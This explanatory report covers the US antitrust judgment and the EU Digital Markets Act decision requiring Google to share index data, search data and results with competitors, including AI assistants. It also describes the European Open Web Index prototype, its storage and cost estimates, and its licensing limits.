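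Companies must renew their status every year. The plaintiffs called this unnecessary red tape, but the judge shared Google's worry that a company might collect the data and then abandon its plans to compete. The judge expects Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to have no trouble renewing.

### What Google must provide

| | Index data | Search data | Search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | A list of the pages in Google's web index, with basic facts about each | US users' data behind two of Google's ranking systems | Ranked results for each query, in real time |
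| Timing | Within 30 days of approval, with no schedule for updates | At least twice | For five years, up to a limit that falls over time |
| Price | Google's marginal cost | Google's marginal cost | No worse than any other customer's |

For every page in its web index, Google must disclose an identification number, the page's address and which pages it considers duplicates. It must also disclose when it first saw the address, when it last crawled the page, the page's spam score and a device-type flag, presumably for mobile or desktop.

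A rival could therefore learn that the maker of the Lumo 3 baby monitor has a recall page, that Google crawled it that morning, and that Google doesn't consider it spam. The rival wouldn't get the text of the recall notice without sending its own crawler, which the site might block.

The list also leaves out Google's measures of each page's quality and popularity. Google doesn't have to share its separate indexes of images, videos and other specialised material. The judge declined to make it share advertising data, because the plaintiffs hadn't shown how that would increase competition.

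FindLaw describes the index disclosure in the September decision as a "one-time data release". Google later proposed adding "on a one-time basis" to the judgment. The final text omits those words, but it doesn't require a second copy of the index. It does explicitly require at least two releases of search data. The most natural reading is that each company gets a single snapshot of the index, although the plaintiffs could ask the court for more.

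The search data Google must share comes from two systems. Glue draws on records of queries and how people responded to the results, and RankEmbed matches queries and pages by meaning. The data covers users in the United States and includes commercial, local and rare queries. Google doesn't have to share its algorithms, ranking signals or trained language models.

Companies can use both kinds of data to improve their own search systems, but can't share or sell the datasets without permission from the committee or the court. They can sell their own search results, even if Google's data helped improve them. If Brave qualified and used the data to fill gaps in its index, the assistants that buy from Brave could benefit without qualifying themselves.

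The licence for search results is meant to be temporary, while a company improves its own index. Besides ranked web pages, it covers spelling corrections and the maps, images, videos and information boxes that Google already licenses to others. In the first year, a company can use Google for up to 40 percent of its annual US queries. The court will decide how quickly that limit falls over the next four years.

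A company can choose which queries to send to Google and rearrange the results. Google wanted to keep its usual restrictions, which can include a "Powered by Google" label and a ban on changing the order. The judge refused, partly because OpenAI doesn't want to show users a page of ten links. But Google can stop companies from adding the results to their own indexes, and the judge said companies shouldn't train language models on the results.

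The licence lasts five years from the day a company signs it, even if the judgment expires first. Google wanted every licence to end with the judgment. DuckDuckGo warned that this would reward Google for dragging out negotiations, and the judge agreed that late entrants would have too little time to become independent.

### An assistant with 100 million searches a day

Suppose an assistant makes 100 million web searches a day, 60 million of them for people in the United States. In the first year of its licence, it could send Google 40 percent of those US searches, or 24 million a day. It would need its own index or another supplier for the other 76 million.

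The price isn't public. At the $5 per 1,000 searches that Google charges for its limited Custom Search API, 24 million searches a day would cost $120,000 daily, or about $44 million a year.

The assistant would probably save its allowance for difficult queries. If its own index could handle 80 percent of US searches, it would need Google for the other 12 million a day, half of what the licence allows at first. If the limit then fell in equal steps from 40 percent to 8 percent in the fifth year, the assistant could send Google only 9.6 million searches a day in the fourth year. Its own index would have to cover 84 percent of US searches by then, unless it found another supplier.

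The judgment leaves the court to decide how to count use of Google toward the limit, and the method could matter as much as the percentage. If an assistant makes three searches for every question and sends one to Google, only 33 percent of its searches go to Google, but every answer could draw on Google's results. If the court counted questions instead of searches, the assistant would be using Google for 100 percent of them and would break the limit.

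It also excludes "synthetic queries" without defining the term. A model usually writes an assistant's search queries, so a strict reading could exclude nearly all of them. That would make little sense in a judgment that deliberately includes AI companies, and the text requires Google to serve queries that originate from "human end users". A search that a model writes to answer a person's question probably qualifies, but it is less clear whether a search that an agent runs every night without anyone asking does.

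Developers who buy search from the assistant's owner probably would not get Google's results that way. The judge barred licence holders from passing the results on to other companies because the licence is meant to improve the holder's own service. A small developer would have to qualify separately or buy results from an independent index.

The index snapshot would help the assistant find pages it had missed. If the list contained 100 billion addresses and the assistant could crawl a billion pages a day, visiting them all would take 100 days. If the assistant could skip 40 percent of the list by using Google's notes on duplicates and spam, the crawl would take 60 days. The snapshot wouldn't include a recall notice published the next day, so the assistant would still need its own crawler, another supplier or Google's live results.

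The 40 million daily searches from outside the United States aren't eligible for the licence. But the assistant could use Google's data to improve its answers to those searches, because the judge removed wording Google had proposed that would have limited the data to serving users in the United States.

### Is this enough to help a rival?

The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI), a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the judge cut back the plaintiffs' proposals so much that sharing index data and search data may be ineffective. KGI says Google's index appears to be at least ten times as large as its nearest rival's.

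The single snapshot could help most with queries about obscure subjects and least with queries about recent events. The address of an old washing machine manual may still be useful in three years, but a list of news pages is out of date within hours.

Sharma is more optimistic and argues that incomplete inputs can still help competitors if they are fresh, fairly priced and easy to combine. The judgment best meets the last condition, because a company can license Google's results, its advertisements or both, and use other suppliers as well. It is weakest on freshness, since only the licensed results are continuously up to date.

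Google objected that the court's pricing rule would let a company demand the discount Google gives partners who also show its advertisements, without bringing in any advertising revenue. The judge thought this unlikely because search engines make their money from advertising. That assumption is weaker for AI companies, many of which rely on subscriptions. The judge was unwilling to change the rule before such a case arose, and held that Google's expected revenue was a benefit of its illegal conduct.

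Google has also argued that sharing would expose its intellectual property and let competitors reverse-engineer its search engine. The US Department of Justice called the intellectual property arguments exaggerated and said that sharing index data needn't create an undue risk of reverse engineering. Under the final judgment, competitors get none of Google's ranking signals and only a few facts about each page, which gives Google much of the protection it wanted but also makes the data less useful to them.

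Protecting users' privacy is harder. In a brief on the wording of the judgment, Google (2025) opposed letting competitors sell the data they receive. The judge largely agreed, noting that search data is likely to contain highly sensitive information about individuals even after privacy safeguards. Smaller search engines most need data on rare queries, but these are often the most revealing because few people type them. Removing all rare queries would protect people well but leave competitors with data only on common queries, which they can already answer.

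Google complains that a company could free-ride by qualifying and then reselling Google's results under another name. The falling limit, yearly renewal and ban on passing results to others address most of this concern, but they don't guarantee that a company will invest enough to replace Google's results when the licence ends.

Enforcers instead object that Google can still pay Apple and others to make it the default search engine. The contracts can last only one year, and Google can't tie payment for one device or browser setting to another. The same restrictions apply to Gemini. The judge rejected a complete ban on payments because it could harm the companies that receive them.

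In July 2026, enforcers asked the appeals court to reverse that decision, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states warned that Google would remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Vaheesan (2026) also argues, in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, that the remedies don't match the severity of the offence. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government.

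A ban would probably help conventional search engines more than it would help ChatGPT, which grew without default placement. A smaller assistant might need both a ban and better search results.

### Why nobody has the data yet

The judge expected the technical committee to take a year to set up. On January 21, 2026, the court appointed three members, chosen by the Justice Department, a group of states led by Colorado, and Google. PYMNTS reports that enforcers wanted full-time members paid about as much as senior Silicon Valley executives, while Google wanted part-time members paid more like expert witnesses. The three didn't start work fully until March 30 and didn't choose the other two members until May 1.

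In early May, the plaintiffs and the committee still had to create an application process, security standards, privacy safeguards and model licences, according to the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026). They expected companies to get access in late fall 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest. Search data could take longer, because Google has up to six months to build the safeguards after the plaintiffs choose them. If the plaintiffs chose them in January 2027, competitors might have to wait until July.

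On May 7, the judge refused to suspend the sharing requirement during the appeals because sharing was still months away. The ruling let preparations continue but did not give companies earlier access.

Google and the enforcers have also argued about how the committee should work. An applicant has to explain how it plans to compete with Google, and Google can object to the applicant's approval. The states led by Colorado wanted to keep these plans from Google unless the judge ordered their release, while Google wanted its outside lawyers to see them automatically. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) of May 29 lets Google seek the information behind a recommendation to approve a company only if Google believes in good faith that it needs the information to decide whether to object. The judge can settle any dispute over access to a business plan.

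A company like OpenAI might describe unannounced products in its application. The judge worried that giving Google broad access to confidential material would discourage companies from cooperating with the committee. But *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee* (May, 2026) reports that at a hearing in June the judge said Google deserved more information about the committee itself.

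The committee has wide powers to inspect Google's documents, source code and algorithms. KGI's *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026) emphasises that enforcing the judgment will require technical expertise and robust monitoring over time. In August, the parties were still settling employment terms for the committee's members and staff, including which companies they could work for afterwards.

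The US Department of Justice and Google's *Joint Status Report* (2026) of August 14 lists 11 competitors only to restrict where departing members and staff can work. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Perplexity, Meta, Microsoft, Brave and DeepSeek. Being listed doesn't make a company a Qualified Competitor, and DeepSeek, which is Chinese, could have trouble meeting the national security condition. The report doesn't mention any approved company, and there has been no public sign of an approval since.

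The dispute over implementation continued in October, when Google accused enforcers of trying to impose unreasonable measures that go beyond the judge's decision, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Such objections could further delay access, since Google can take them to the court.

### What the appeals could change

Google wants the appeals court to overturn the finding that it broke the law. It mainly argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). In other words, Google says it won its position by offering a better product, not through its exclusive contracts.

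The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. If Google wins completely, it would no longer have to share data and results, possibly before any competitor had used them. If the enforcers win on payments, Google could lose its main way of buying default placement, but competitors would still get only the limited data the judgment provides unless the court changed that too.

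## What must Google share with rivals under EU law?

Article 6(11) of the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires Google to share its search data with competing search engines that request it. The terms must be "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory", and Google must anonymise any personal data. The DMA is a 2022 law that sets rules in advance for the largest technology platforms, known as gatekeepers, and Google runs the only search engine with that status. The EU's order on Google's search data rests on this law and doesn't depend on the US appeals.

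Google has had to share search data with competitors since March 2024, but they showed almost no interest in the data it offered. On July 16, 2026, the European Commission adopted a decision specifying how Google must comply. Search engines and chatbots will get a much more detailed record of what people search for, but not Google's index or a licence to show its results.

### Why Google's first offer found one licensee

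Google opened its licensing programme the day before the duty began. More than two years later, the programme had one licensee, which had bought only a small sample, according to PPC Land's account of the decision.

The main problem was a privacy filter that withheld any query unless at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed the identical text within the previous 13 months. Few queries could pass, because 80 to 90 percent of distinct queries are each typed by only one user over such a period. Google's filters removed 90 to 100 percent of distinct queries and 30 to 40 percent of all searches. The second figure is lower because people often repeat popular queries.

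Google shares data about a query only if at least 30 signed-in users have typed it with the same wording. Suppose the maker of the Lumo 3 baby monitor announces a recall, and 29 signed-in people search for "lumo 3 recall serial number" while another 29 search for "lumo 3 serial number recall". Google withholds both queries, the results those people saw and the links they clicked, so a competitor gets no data on any of the 58 searches. If one more signed-in person used the first wording, that query would go on an approved list for five years. Google would still release figures for a particular result only if at least five signed-in users had seen it.

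The data was also 4.5 months old on average when it arrived, and Google released it only quarterly. A full quarterly dataset cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million, depending on the buyer's revenue, so a large company would have paid almost €40 million a year. At Google's top rate of €9 per 1,000 unique queries, the highest price implies about 1.1 billion queries. These were common queries that smaller search engines can already answer fairly well.

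### Who can apply

Google wanted to keep chatbots out of the programme. It classed them as virtual assistants and argued that they can't handle queries where someone enters a website's name to reach it. The Commission replied that EU law covers any service that lets people search, in principle, all websites on any subject, whatever form the results take. It added that chatbots provide links to websites.

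A chatbot or search engine must meet these conditions:

- It has offered search in the EU for at least two years, or its founders set it up less than two years ago and it has raised more than €50 million.
- It has averaged at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU over the past year.
- It is not under EU sanctions or the control of a non-EU state that poses a serious cybersecurity or data protection risk.
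- It keeps the data in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, or protects it to an equivalent standard elsewhere.

ChatGPT, with 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, easily passes the size test, but a year-old start-up with €5 million would fail, however good its technology. The Commission accepts that some genuine newcomers will be excluded, but suggests that they could benefit indirectly if recipients of Google's data improve the results they license to smaller search engines.

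Google checks whether applicants qualify. The Wolters Kluwer legal analysis *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* objects to Google assessing a competitor's links to foreign governments. Public authorities normally make such judgments, using intelligence and diplomatic sources that Google lacks.

### What recipients will get

| | Google's 2024 offer | The 2026 decision |
|---|---|---|
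| Form | Totals for each query and result | Individual searches |
| Delivery | Quarterly, 4.5 months old on average | Daily, at least seven days old |
| Location | Country | Region, if enough people searched there |
| Behaviour | Number of clicks | Order and length of clicks, returns to the results page, hovering and scrolling |
| AI features | AI Overviews | AI Overviews and AI Mode |
| Longest access | Three years | Five years for each recipient |

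The extra detail about behaviour matters because a click doesn't prove that a page was useful. In *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*, Ted, a privacy specialist whom the Commission paid to help with the case, describes a search about chess. Ted typed "grand prix", saw nothing relevant and changed the query to "grand prix attack", the name of an opening. Ted left the first page after 1.5 seconds but spent 37.8 seconds on the second, a Reddit discussion. Google's old dataset would have counted one click for each page. With the new data, a competitor could see that the reader stayed longer on the second.

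Recipients will also see the address of every unpaid result shown to a user, which can help them find pages missing from their own indexes. They will know where advertisements appeared and whether people clicked them, but not which pages the advertisements led to. This information still helps them interpret clicks on unpaid results. If most people who type an ambiguous abbreviation click an advertisement, the few remaining clicks may misrepresent what the abbreviation usually means.

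The largest gap in what Google must share is data from Gemini, its main chatbot. The Commission considers Gemini a way of using Google Search but has left the terms for sharing its data to later talks with Google. Competitors will therefore get data on how people use AI Mode before they get any from Gemini.

### How the new anonymisation works

Google must put each day's searches through five steps:

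1. It removes account names, network addresses, device identifiers and the time of day, and puts the records in random order.
2. It splits each query into names, addresses, phone numbers and single words. It drops the record unless more than 50 signed-in users in the EEA have included each of these in their queries over the past 13 months.
3. It drops very long queries, using a limit for each language that 95 percent of unique queries fall below.
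4. It replaces the user's location with a region of roughly 150,000 to 800,000 people, then checks that at least 1,000 signed-in users searched that day with the same region, language and type of device. If there are too few, it gives only the country. If there are still too few, it drops the record.
5. It links up to three queries from one person if that person was refining the same search, as Ted was in changing "grand prix" to "grand prix attack".

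The second step is meant to catch secrets such as passwords and parcel tracking numbers, but it also removes many harmless typing errors. The third step guards against people accidentally pasting private documents into the search box.

The recall query that 29 people typed now has a good chance of being shared. "Recall", "serial" and "number" are common words, so the result depends on "lumo". If more than 50 people have used that word in any query, perhaps while shopping for the monitor, Google can share even a recall query that only one person typed. If only those 29 people have ever searched for the Lumo, Google will still drop the query. New products and names in breaking news will be missing from the shared data until enough people search for them and Google makes its monthly update to the list of permitted words.

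The test of names and words removes 10 to 20 percent of unique queries, compared with at least 90 percent under Google's method. The length limit, which Ted puts somewhere between 50 and 75 characters for English, removes some more. The parent's original question, "Is there a recall on the Lumo 3 baby monitor this week?", has 55 characters, so it might be removed. The limit affects assistants less than it seems to, because their models usually turn such questions into shorter queries.

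### Why 1,000 people can reveal more than 30

Google's old rule set a threshold of 30 people who had typed the same words. The new threshold of 1,000 is not necessarily stricter, because it counts everyone who shares a region, a language and a type of device on the same day, whatever they typed.

Suppose 1,200 people in one French region search in French on their phones on a Tuesday, and one of them types a query that nobody else has ever typed. The old rule removes the query because only one person typed it, while the new rule counts all 1,200 people and keeps the query if its words are common enough. A recipient knows that someone in the group typed the query, but not who.

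The large group also makes it hard to link one person's searches. If 1,000 people each make five searches, the group's file contains 5,000 records in random order. For any one record, only four of the other 4,999 come from the same person, so a random guess would be right about 0.08 percent of the time. Most groups will be much larger than the minimum. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* puts 95 percent of users in groups of at least 29,000, while Ted gives 25,000.

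In 2006, the internet company AOL published search logs with a number in place of each user's name. Because each number connected a user's searches, journalists were able to identify people by reading those searches together.

Group size can't protect someone whose query identifies them. "Lighthouse keeper depression treatment" consists of common words, but in a region with one lighthouse it seems to point to one person. Wolters Kluwer identifies such combinations as a remaining weakness. However, Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable* (2026) argues that a rare query need not reveal who typed it, since the lighthouse keeper's worried sister, for example, might have typed this one.

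### Limits on use, audits and price

Recipients can use the data only to improve their search services, including the search that grounds a chatbot's answers. They can't use it to train a general-purpose language model, build advertising profiles or systematically copy Google's results. For example, OpenAI could discover from the data that its index lacks the Lumo recall page and send its crawler there, but it couldn't look up a user's query in the dataset and return the pages Google had shown.

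The ban on training may be awkward to apply. In many assistants, the general-purpose model writes the search queries, which is one of the skills the data could improve. A company would probably need a separate model to write queries.

Recipients must keep the data separate from their other systems and delete it after 13 months. They can't pass it on or try to identify anyone in it. An independent auditor must approve their safeguards before they receive any data, then check compliance within six months and every year after that. A company that breaks the rules risks losing its access.

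Google can charge for the cost of preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a limited return on the capital it needs for that work. Recipients divide the common set-up costs equally, based on the number of companies ready when access opens. If those costs were €20 million (an invented figure), ten companies would pay €2 million each, while four would pay €5 million each. Google may add a further margin for very large companies, such as those worth at least €75 billion.

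Wolters Kluwer points out that, because prices will be low, Google will earn almost nothing from sharing its data and could lose users to the companies that receive it. Google therefore has more reason to delay or to make the data less useful than a company that licenses a patent, which usually wants many customers and may try to overcharge them. The analysis also criticises the lack of a compulsory independent audit of Google's costs, although the Commission can audit them itself.

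### Google's objections

In April 2026, Google sent the Commission a paper arguing that Article 6(11) doesn't require it to support grounding for generative AI. The Commission answered that grounding is a search function because a chatbot's search component does the same job as a conventional search engine. The US judge took a similar view of chatbots that search the web. But the EU gave Google part of what it wanted by banning the use of the shared data to train general-purpose models. The data may be used to improve how a chatbot finds pages, but not to improve the underlying model.

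Google also objected, as it had in the US case, that competitors could use the data to imitate its algorithms, and it called this an expropriation of its intellectual property. The Commission replied that the law expressly lists ranking data among the data Google must share, and that Google doesn't have to share the algorithms themselves. A competitor could still learn something about the algorithms from billions of ranked results, which is presumably why the decision bans systematic copying.

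The privacy dispute attracted more attention. Google's Sergei Vassilvitskii said that a Google team that simulates attacks had identified users "in less than two hours" under the draft rules, according to TechRadar's *Google is not collaborative and not in the spirit of complying*. Google told Politico that it had matched some people to sensitive details such as pregnancy. Lukasz Olejnik, an independent security researcher, also called the draft a serious risk to Europeans' privacy.

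PPC Land describes several answers from the Commission. Google's testing lasted at least two months and involved 10 to 15 engineers, outside experts and a lot of computing power. The testers also worked without the access controls and monitoring that recipients must have. Most importantly, they looked for the worst cases. The Commission would have considered the risk too high if an attacker could reliably find a chosen person's searches, name the person who made a randomly chosen search, or identify many people by fairly simple methods. It found that none of Google's examples met any of these criteria.

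But Google's work did expose weaknesses in the draft. Ted acknowledges that the Commission responded to some of the findings by enlarging the regions, removing the addresses of advertisements and raising the minimum group size from 50 to 1,000. The two-hour claim is therefore useful evidence about the draft, but not about the final rules.

The Commission's own tests were fairly reassuring. Its experts tried to work out which searches came from the same person. When two queries were on similar topics, they succeeded as little as 10 percent of the time in a group of 1,000 queries, and for unrelated queries they did little better than guessing. But for very similar queries, the rate was about 50 percent even in a group of 5,000. The experts also used a language model to propose 30,000 sets of linked searches and checked the five that looked most sensitive. None directly identified anyone, but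 five sets are too few to justify much confidence.

Google proposed replacing each rare query with the most similar common one. The Commission objected that this could change the meaning. For example, "bus from dundrum to red cow", a query about two places in Dublin, became "dundrum to red cow", which could equally come from someone who wants to drive. Over 13 months, fewer than 10 percent of unique queries would have kept their original wording.

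*Anonymizing search click-and-query data while maintaining utility* (Jerome, 2026) describes another method, which removed 7.25 percent of DuckDuckGo's English searches and would remove an estimated 2 percent at Google's volume. Jerome works for DuckDuckGo, which would benefit from more complete data. These figures are shares of all searches, so they aren't comparable with the Commission's 10 to 20 percent of unique queries.

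Google and the Commission also disagree about what the law requires. Google argues that it must make identification practically impossible before the data leaves its systems, and that contracts can't make up for weak anonymisation. The Commission relies on both anonymisation and contracts, and its anonymisation rules protect only the person who typed the query. If Alice searches for Bob, Google has to hide Alice's identity, but Bob's name can stay if enough people have searched for it. Recipients must still follow EU data protection law when they handle the names that remain. Wolters Kluwer thinks the final rules are much safer than the draft but doubts that they clearly meet the law's usual standard for anonymisation.

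The responses to the public consultation are weak evidence of who is right. Google contacted more than 60 outside parties about it, and at least 30 of them responded, mostly agreeing with Google. Google confirmed that it had paid several respondents for taking part.

### How the EU and US orders compare

| | US judgment | EU decision |
|---|---|---|
| Index data | A list of the pages in Google's web index | None |
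| Search data | At least two releases | Daily batches, at least seven days old |
| Syndication | Live results, for a limited share of a company's US queries | None |
| Price | Marginal cost for data; no worse than other customers' terms for results | Cost of sharing plus a limited return |
| Duration | Six years, with five-year licences for results | Up to five years for each recipient, while Google remains a gatekeeper |

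The International Center for Law & Economics' *Comparing the EU DMA to the Search-Query Data-Sharing Remedy* describes the US approach to search data as narrower and the EU's as continuous. The EU order is more useful to a company that wants to improve an existing index, because the company can see each day which pages satisfied people about a week earlier and adjust its crawling and ranking.

The EU order is much less useful to a company without an index. The data includes addresses only for pages that Google showed to someone, and the recipient has to crawl those pages itself, as with the US list.

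An assistant with a US licence could use Google's live results to find a recall that a manufacturer announced this morning, but the EU order doesn't provide equivalent access.

### Deadlines and the court case

The Commission required Google to publish an application page by the end of August 2026, provide model licences in September, finish the anonymised dataset in November and set its prices by January 2027. On its programme page, Google offered licence agreements from September 17 and promised samples from November 16. Neither Google nor the Commission appears to have confirmed publicly that the full dataset was ready on time.

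Once a company has passed its first audit, signed a licence and accepted the price, Google has ten days to give it access. The first deliveries could come early in 2027. Wolters Kluwer warns that the timetable could slip if the Commission rejects Google's pricing method, because competitors have no right to temporary access while the two sides settle it.

Google has also challenged the decision in court. It announced the case on September 29, 2026, along with a separate one on opening its Android system to other companies' AI services. Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director for competition, said the order would cause "irreversible harm to user privacy", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*.

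The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports that Google also asked the EU's General Court to suspend the order during the case. The court doesn't appear to have ruled on that request. If it refuses, rivals could start using Google's data long before the court decides whether the Commission was entitled to order its release.

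## Could an open web index replace the commercial ones?

The EU order gives Google's competitors search data but no index, and the US judgment gives them a list of addresses they have to crawl themselves. A more ambitious proposal is for governments to pay for an index that anyone can build on. Researchers in Europe have built a working prototype, the Open Web Index. It can't currently replace Google's or Microsoft's index, because it is much smaller and its licence allows only research.

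### The case for a public index

The proposal goes back to Dirk Lewandowski, who studies search engines at Hamburg University of Applied Sciences. In *Why we need an independent index of the Web* (2014), Lewandowski argued that governments shouldn't fund a single rival to Google. Poor marketing or an ugly interface could make it fail, and the public money would all be lost, while even a success would add only one more search engine. Lewandowski wanted many rankings to compete because every ranking reflects choices that aren't purely technical, and thought it made almost no difference whether a market had two search engines or four.

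The index is the most expensive obstacle for a newcomer. Lewandowski proposed building it once, with public money, and letting many companies, libraries and researchers build services on top of it. *The Web Is Missing an Essential Part of Infrastructure* later described this as separating the infrastructure of search from the services.

A search API is a poor substitute for an index, because the customer receives a limited number of results that the supplier has already ranked. Bing's API normally returned 50 results, and Bing charged extra for more, up to a limit of 1,000. If Bing had ranked the Lumo 3 recall notice 1,200th, a customer with a better ranking method could not have moved it up, because the API would not have returned it. Lewandowski's index would supply the full text of as many pages as the customer wanted, along with everything the index had recorded about them. Only large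 users would pay a fee.

Lewandowski guessed that an open web index would cost several hundred million euros, too much for one country, and compared it to roads and the electricity grid. The comparison with roads slightly understates the upkeep, because an unmaintained road stays usable for years, while an index starts to go out of date the day crawling stops.

### How the Open Web Index works

OpenWebSearch.eu, a consortium of 14 research organisations and computing centres in seven countries, developed the prototype between September 2022 and February 2026. Its system is federated, which means several centres crawl, process and store separate parts of the web under common rules.

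A program at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, keeps the list of known web addresses, called the frontier, and assigns them to crawlers at the different centres. The frontier held 6.68 billion records when CERN described it. CERN had to replace the database that stored it because nearly all of the work was writing new entries, which the old database handled badly. *OpenWebSearch.eu* (Granitzer, 2026), a presentation by the project's coordinator, lists 25 virtual machines at CERN and at centres in Czechia, Germany and Finland.

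Suppose the frontier assigns the Lumo 3 recall notice to the Czech centre. The crawler there downloads the page and records whether the site allows its use for generative AI, and that record stays with the page. The next day, the centre's supercomputer processes everything the crawler has collected, extracting the main text, identifying the language and looking for details such as place names. *OpenWebSearch.eu* (Granitzer, Hayek and colleagues, 2025) reports that one batch of about 1.4 terabytes took 3.5 hours to process and 1.5 hours to index, and that copying the results into storage took another 1.5 hours.

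The indexing step produces an inverted index, which lists, for each word, the pages that contain it. If "lumo" appears on pages 17 and 52, and "recall" on pages 8, 52 and 90, a search for both words finds page 52 without reading any of the others. The index also records how often each word appears on a page and how long the page is, which is enough for a simple ranking.

The project divides each day's index into smaller files called shards, usually one per language, which users can download separately. One centre produces 300 to 450 shards a day. The shards use a common format that several open-source search programs can read. Storage software presents the files at different centres as a single collection, from which a developer can select, for example, only German pages from November. Developers can also upload their own additions for others to use.

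*The Open Web Index* (Hendriksen, Dinzinger et al., 2024) leaves some of the harder problems to whoever downloads the index. It comes in shards that each contain only the pages crawled on one day, so a search service has to combine many days of shards and discard old versions of pages. For example, if a manufacturer adds serial numbers to a recall notice, the old and new versions will be in different shards. The service can keep a small index of changes beside the main one, or rebuild the whole index periodically. Hendriksen and colleagues hadn't settled which was better.

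The developer also has to provide the ranking, the servers and the interface. *Supporting Vertical Web Search and Customized Search Applications* (Gürtl, Nussbaumer and Gütl, 2025) describes MOSAIC, a free software framework that reduces this work for search engines that cover one subject. CERN used it to build Nooon, which searches 2.59 million pages about disability.

The most useful addition for AI assistants would be search by meaning, which requires a list of numbers called an embedding for each page or passage. Granitzer reports embeddings for 119 million documents, about 1 percent of the index. They take up 884 gigabytes, or roughly 7,400 bytes each. At that rate, embeddings for the whole index would take up about 80 terabytes, more than the index itself, though compression can greatly reduce this.

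### What the project had built by August 2026

In August 2026, the consortium reported that it had crawled about 39 billion URLs in 185 languages, producing about 1,400 terabytes of raw data and an index of about 49 terabytes. The EU had contributed €8.5 million.

The 39 billion figure counts repeat visits, so it overstates the size of the index. According to Granitzer, only about 12 billion of the pages were unique, and 10.7 billion of those were in the index, about a quarter of the 40 billion pages that Brave claims. The number of websites they come from is also unclear, since the consortium's announcement lists 28 million hosts and Granitzer's slides list 75 million domains.

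CERN's *European project to make web search more open and ethical*, published when the pilot opened in June 2025, gave a target of indexing 30 to 50 percent of the text-based web by the end of that year. The project almost certainly missed that target, although nobody knows exactly how large the text-based web is. Google's index had about 400 billion documents in 2020, according to testimony Granitzer cites from the US antitrust case, and the project's 10.7 billion is less than 3 percent of that.

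The gaps have already affected users. DTCommerce, a project that helps shops fill their online catalogues, planned to get its product information mainly from the Open Web Index, but the index didn't have what the team needed, according to OpenWebSearch.eu's *From shop counter to online catalogue*. A service that checks for product recalls could easily have the same problem.

### What an index of Google's size would need

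The project's figures allow a rough estimate of how much storage a much larger index would take:

1.25 PiB ÷ 39 billion URLs ≈ 36,000 bytes of raw data per URL

45 TiB ÷ 10.7 billion indexed pages ≈ 4,600 bytes of index per page

The first calculation uses all 39 billion URLs because the raw data includes every repeat visit. The second uses only the pages in the index. The table applies both results to Google's 400 billion documents and to the 100 billion pages that Google processes for possible indexing. A petabyte is 1,000 terabytes.

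| | Open Web Index | 100 billion pages | 400 billion pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 1.4 petabytes | 3.6 petabytes | 14.4 petabytes |
| Index | 0.05 petabytes | 0.5 petabytes | 1.8 petabytes |

A large computing centre could easily handle these amounts. Yet Granitzer and colleagues estimate that Google's index holds several hundred petabytes. Images and video probably explain most of the difference. Granitzer's slides allow a factor of 10 to 50 for multimedia. If that factor applies to the 14.4 petabytes of text, the total is 144 to 720 petabytes.

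Storing pages is easier than crawling and ranking them. The Open Web Index can crawl 100 million URLs a day and has averaged about 20 million. Even at full capacity, a single pass through 400 billion pages would take 11 years. The estimate also leaves out deciding which pages to recrawl every hour and the data needed for good ranking.

Answering queries also costs money. The project publishes files, and someone else has to keep them on fast machines, with spare copies, and search them in a fraction of a second at any time of day. Granitzer acknowledges that the Open Web Index isn't yet a product and has no round-the-clock operation.

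By the same proportional method, if €8.5 million paid for 10.7 billion indexed pages, 400 billion would cost about €318 million, close to Lewandowski's guess. The match is partly luck, because the EU money also paid for research that nobody would need to repeat, and the project received supercomputer time through separate awards.

### Why companies can't use it yet

The licence allows research and development but not commercial use. The University of Passau applies similar terms to a search system it runs on the index. Users can't build that system into a working product or send it automated queries in bulk without permission, so an AI company couldn't use it to ground an assistant's answers.

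Copyright is one reason. A crawler inevitably copies protected articles and pictures. An ordinary search engine keeps those copies private and shows users only a title and a short extract, whereas the Open Web Index gives the text of whole pages to anyone who downloads part of the index. EU law lets researchers copy works for text and data mining, and lets companies do so unless the owner objects, but that permission may not cover passing the copies on to a company that will build a business on them. Databases have their own legal protection, which adds to the risk. In June 2026, the consortium asked the European Commission to settle how the law applies to crawling, indexing and redistributing public web pages.

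Data protection is harder for an open index than for a closed one because other search engines keep their own copies of the data. Web pages often contain names, addresses and other personal details. If someone successfully asks Google to remove a page from its results, Google can do it centrally. The Open Web Index can delete the page from its own files and record the change in a log, as Granitzer and colleagues describe, but a search engine that has already downloaded that part of the index will still have the page until it applies the same deletion. It isn't clear who would be liable if it didn't.

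The EU grant ended in February 2026, and the partners have kept the index going with limited money. They want guaranteed funding from the planned European Competitiveness Fund in the EU's next long-term budget, and a formal public-private partnership to run the index. OpenWebSearch.eu's *42 months in the making* reports that the team was still working on its first search API.

### The projected €4.5 billion benefit

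The consortium often cites a forecast that the index would bring Europe a net benefit of about €4.5 billion over ten years. The figure comes from *Market potential assessment of a European Open Web Index* (2024), which OpenWebSearch.eu commissioned from the consultancy Mücke Roth & Company. The consultants wrote it with the Open Search Foundation, a member of the consortium.

| Over ten years | Billion euros |
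|---|---|
| Direct income from customers | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| All economic benefits, including that income | About 1.7 |
| Benefits to society | 3.5 to 4.0 |
| Costs, implied by the other figures | About 1.2 |
| Net benefit | 4.0 to 4.5 |

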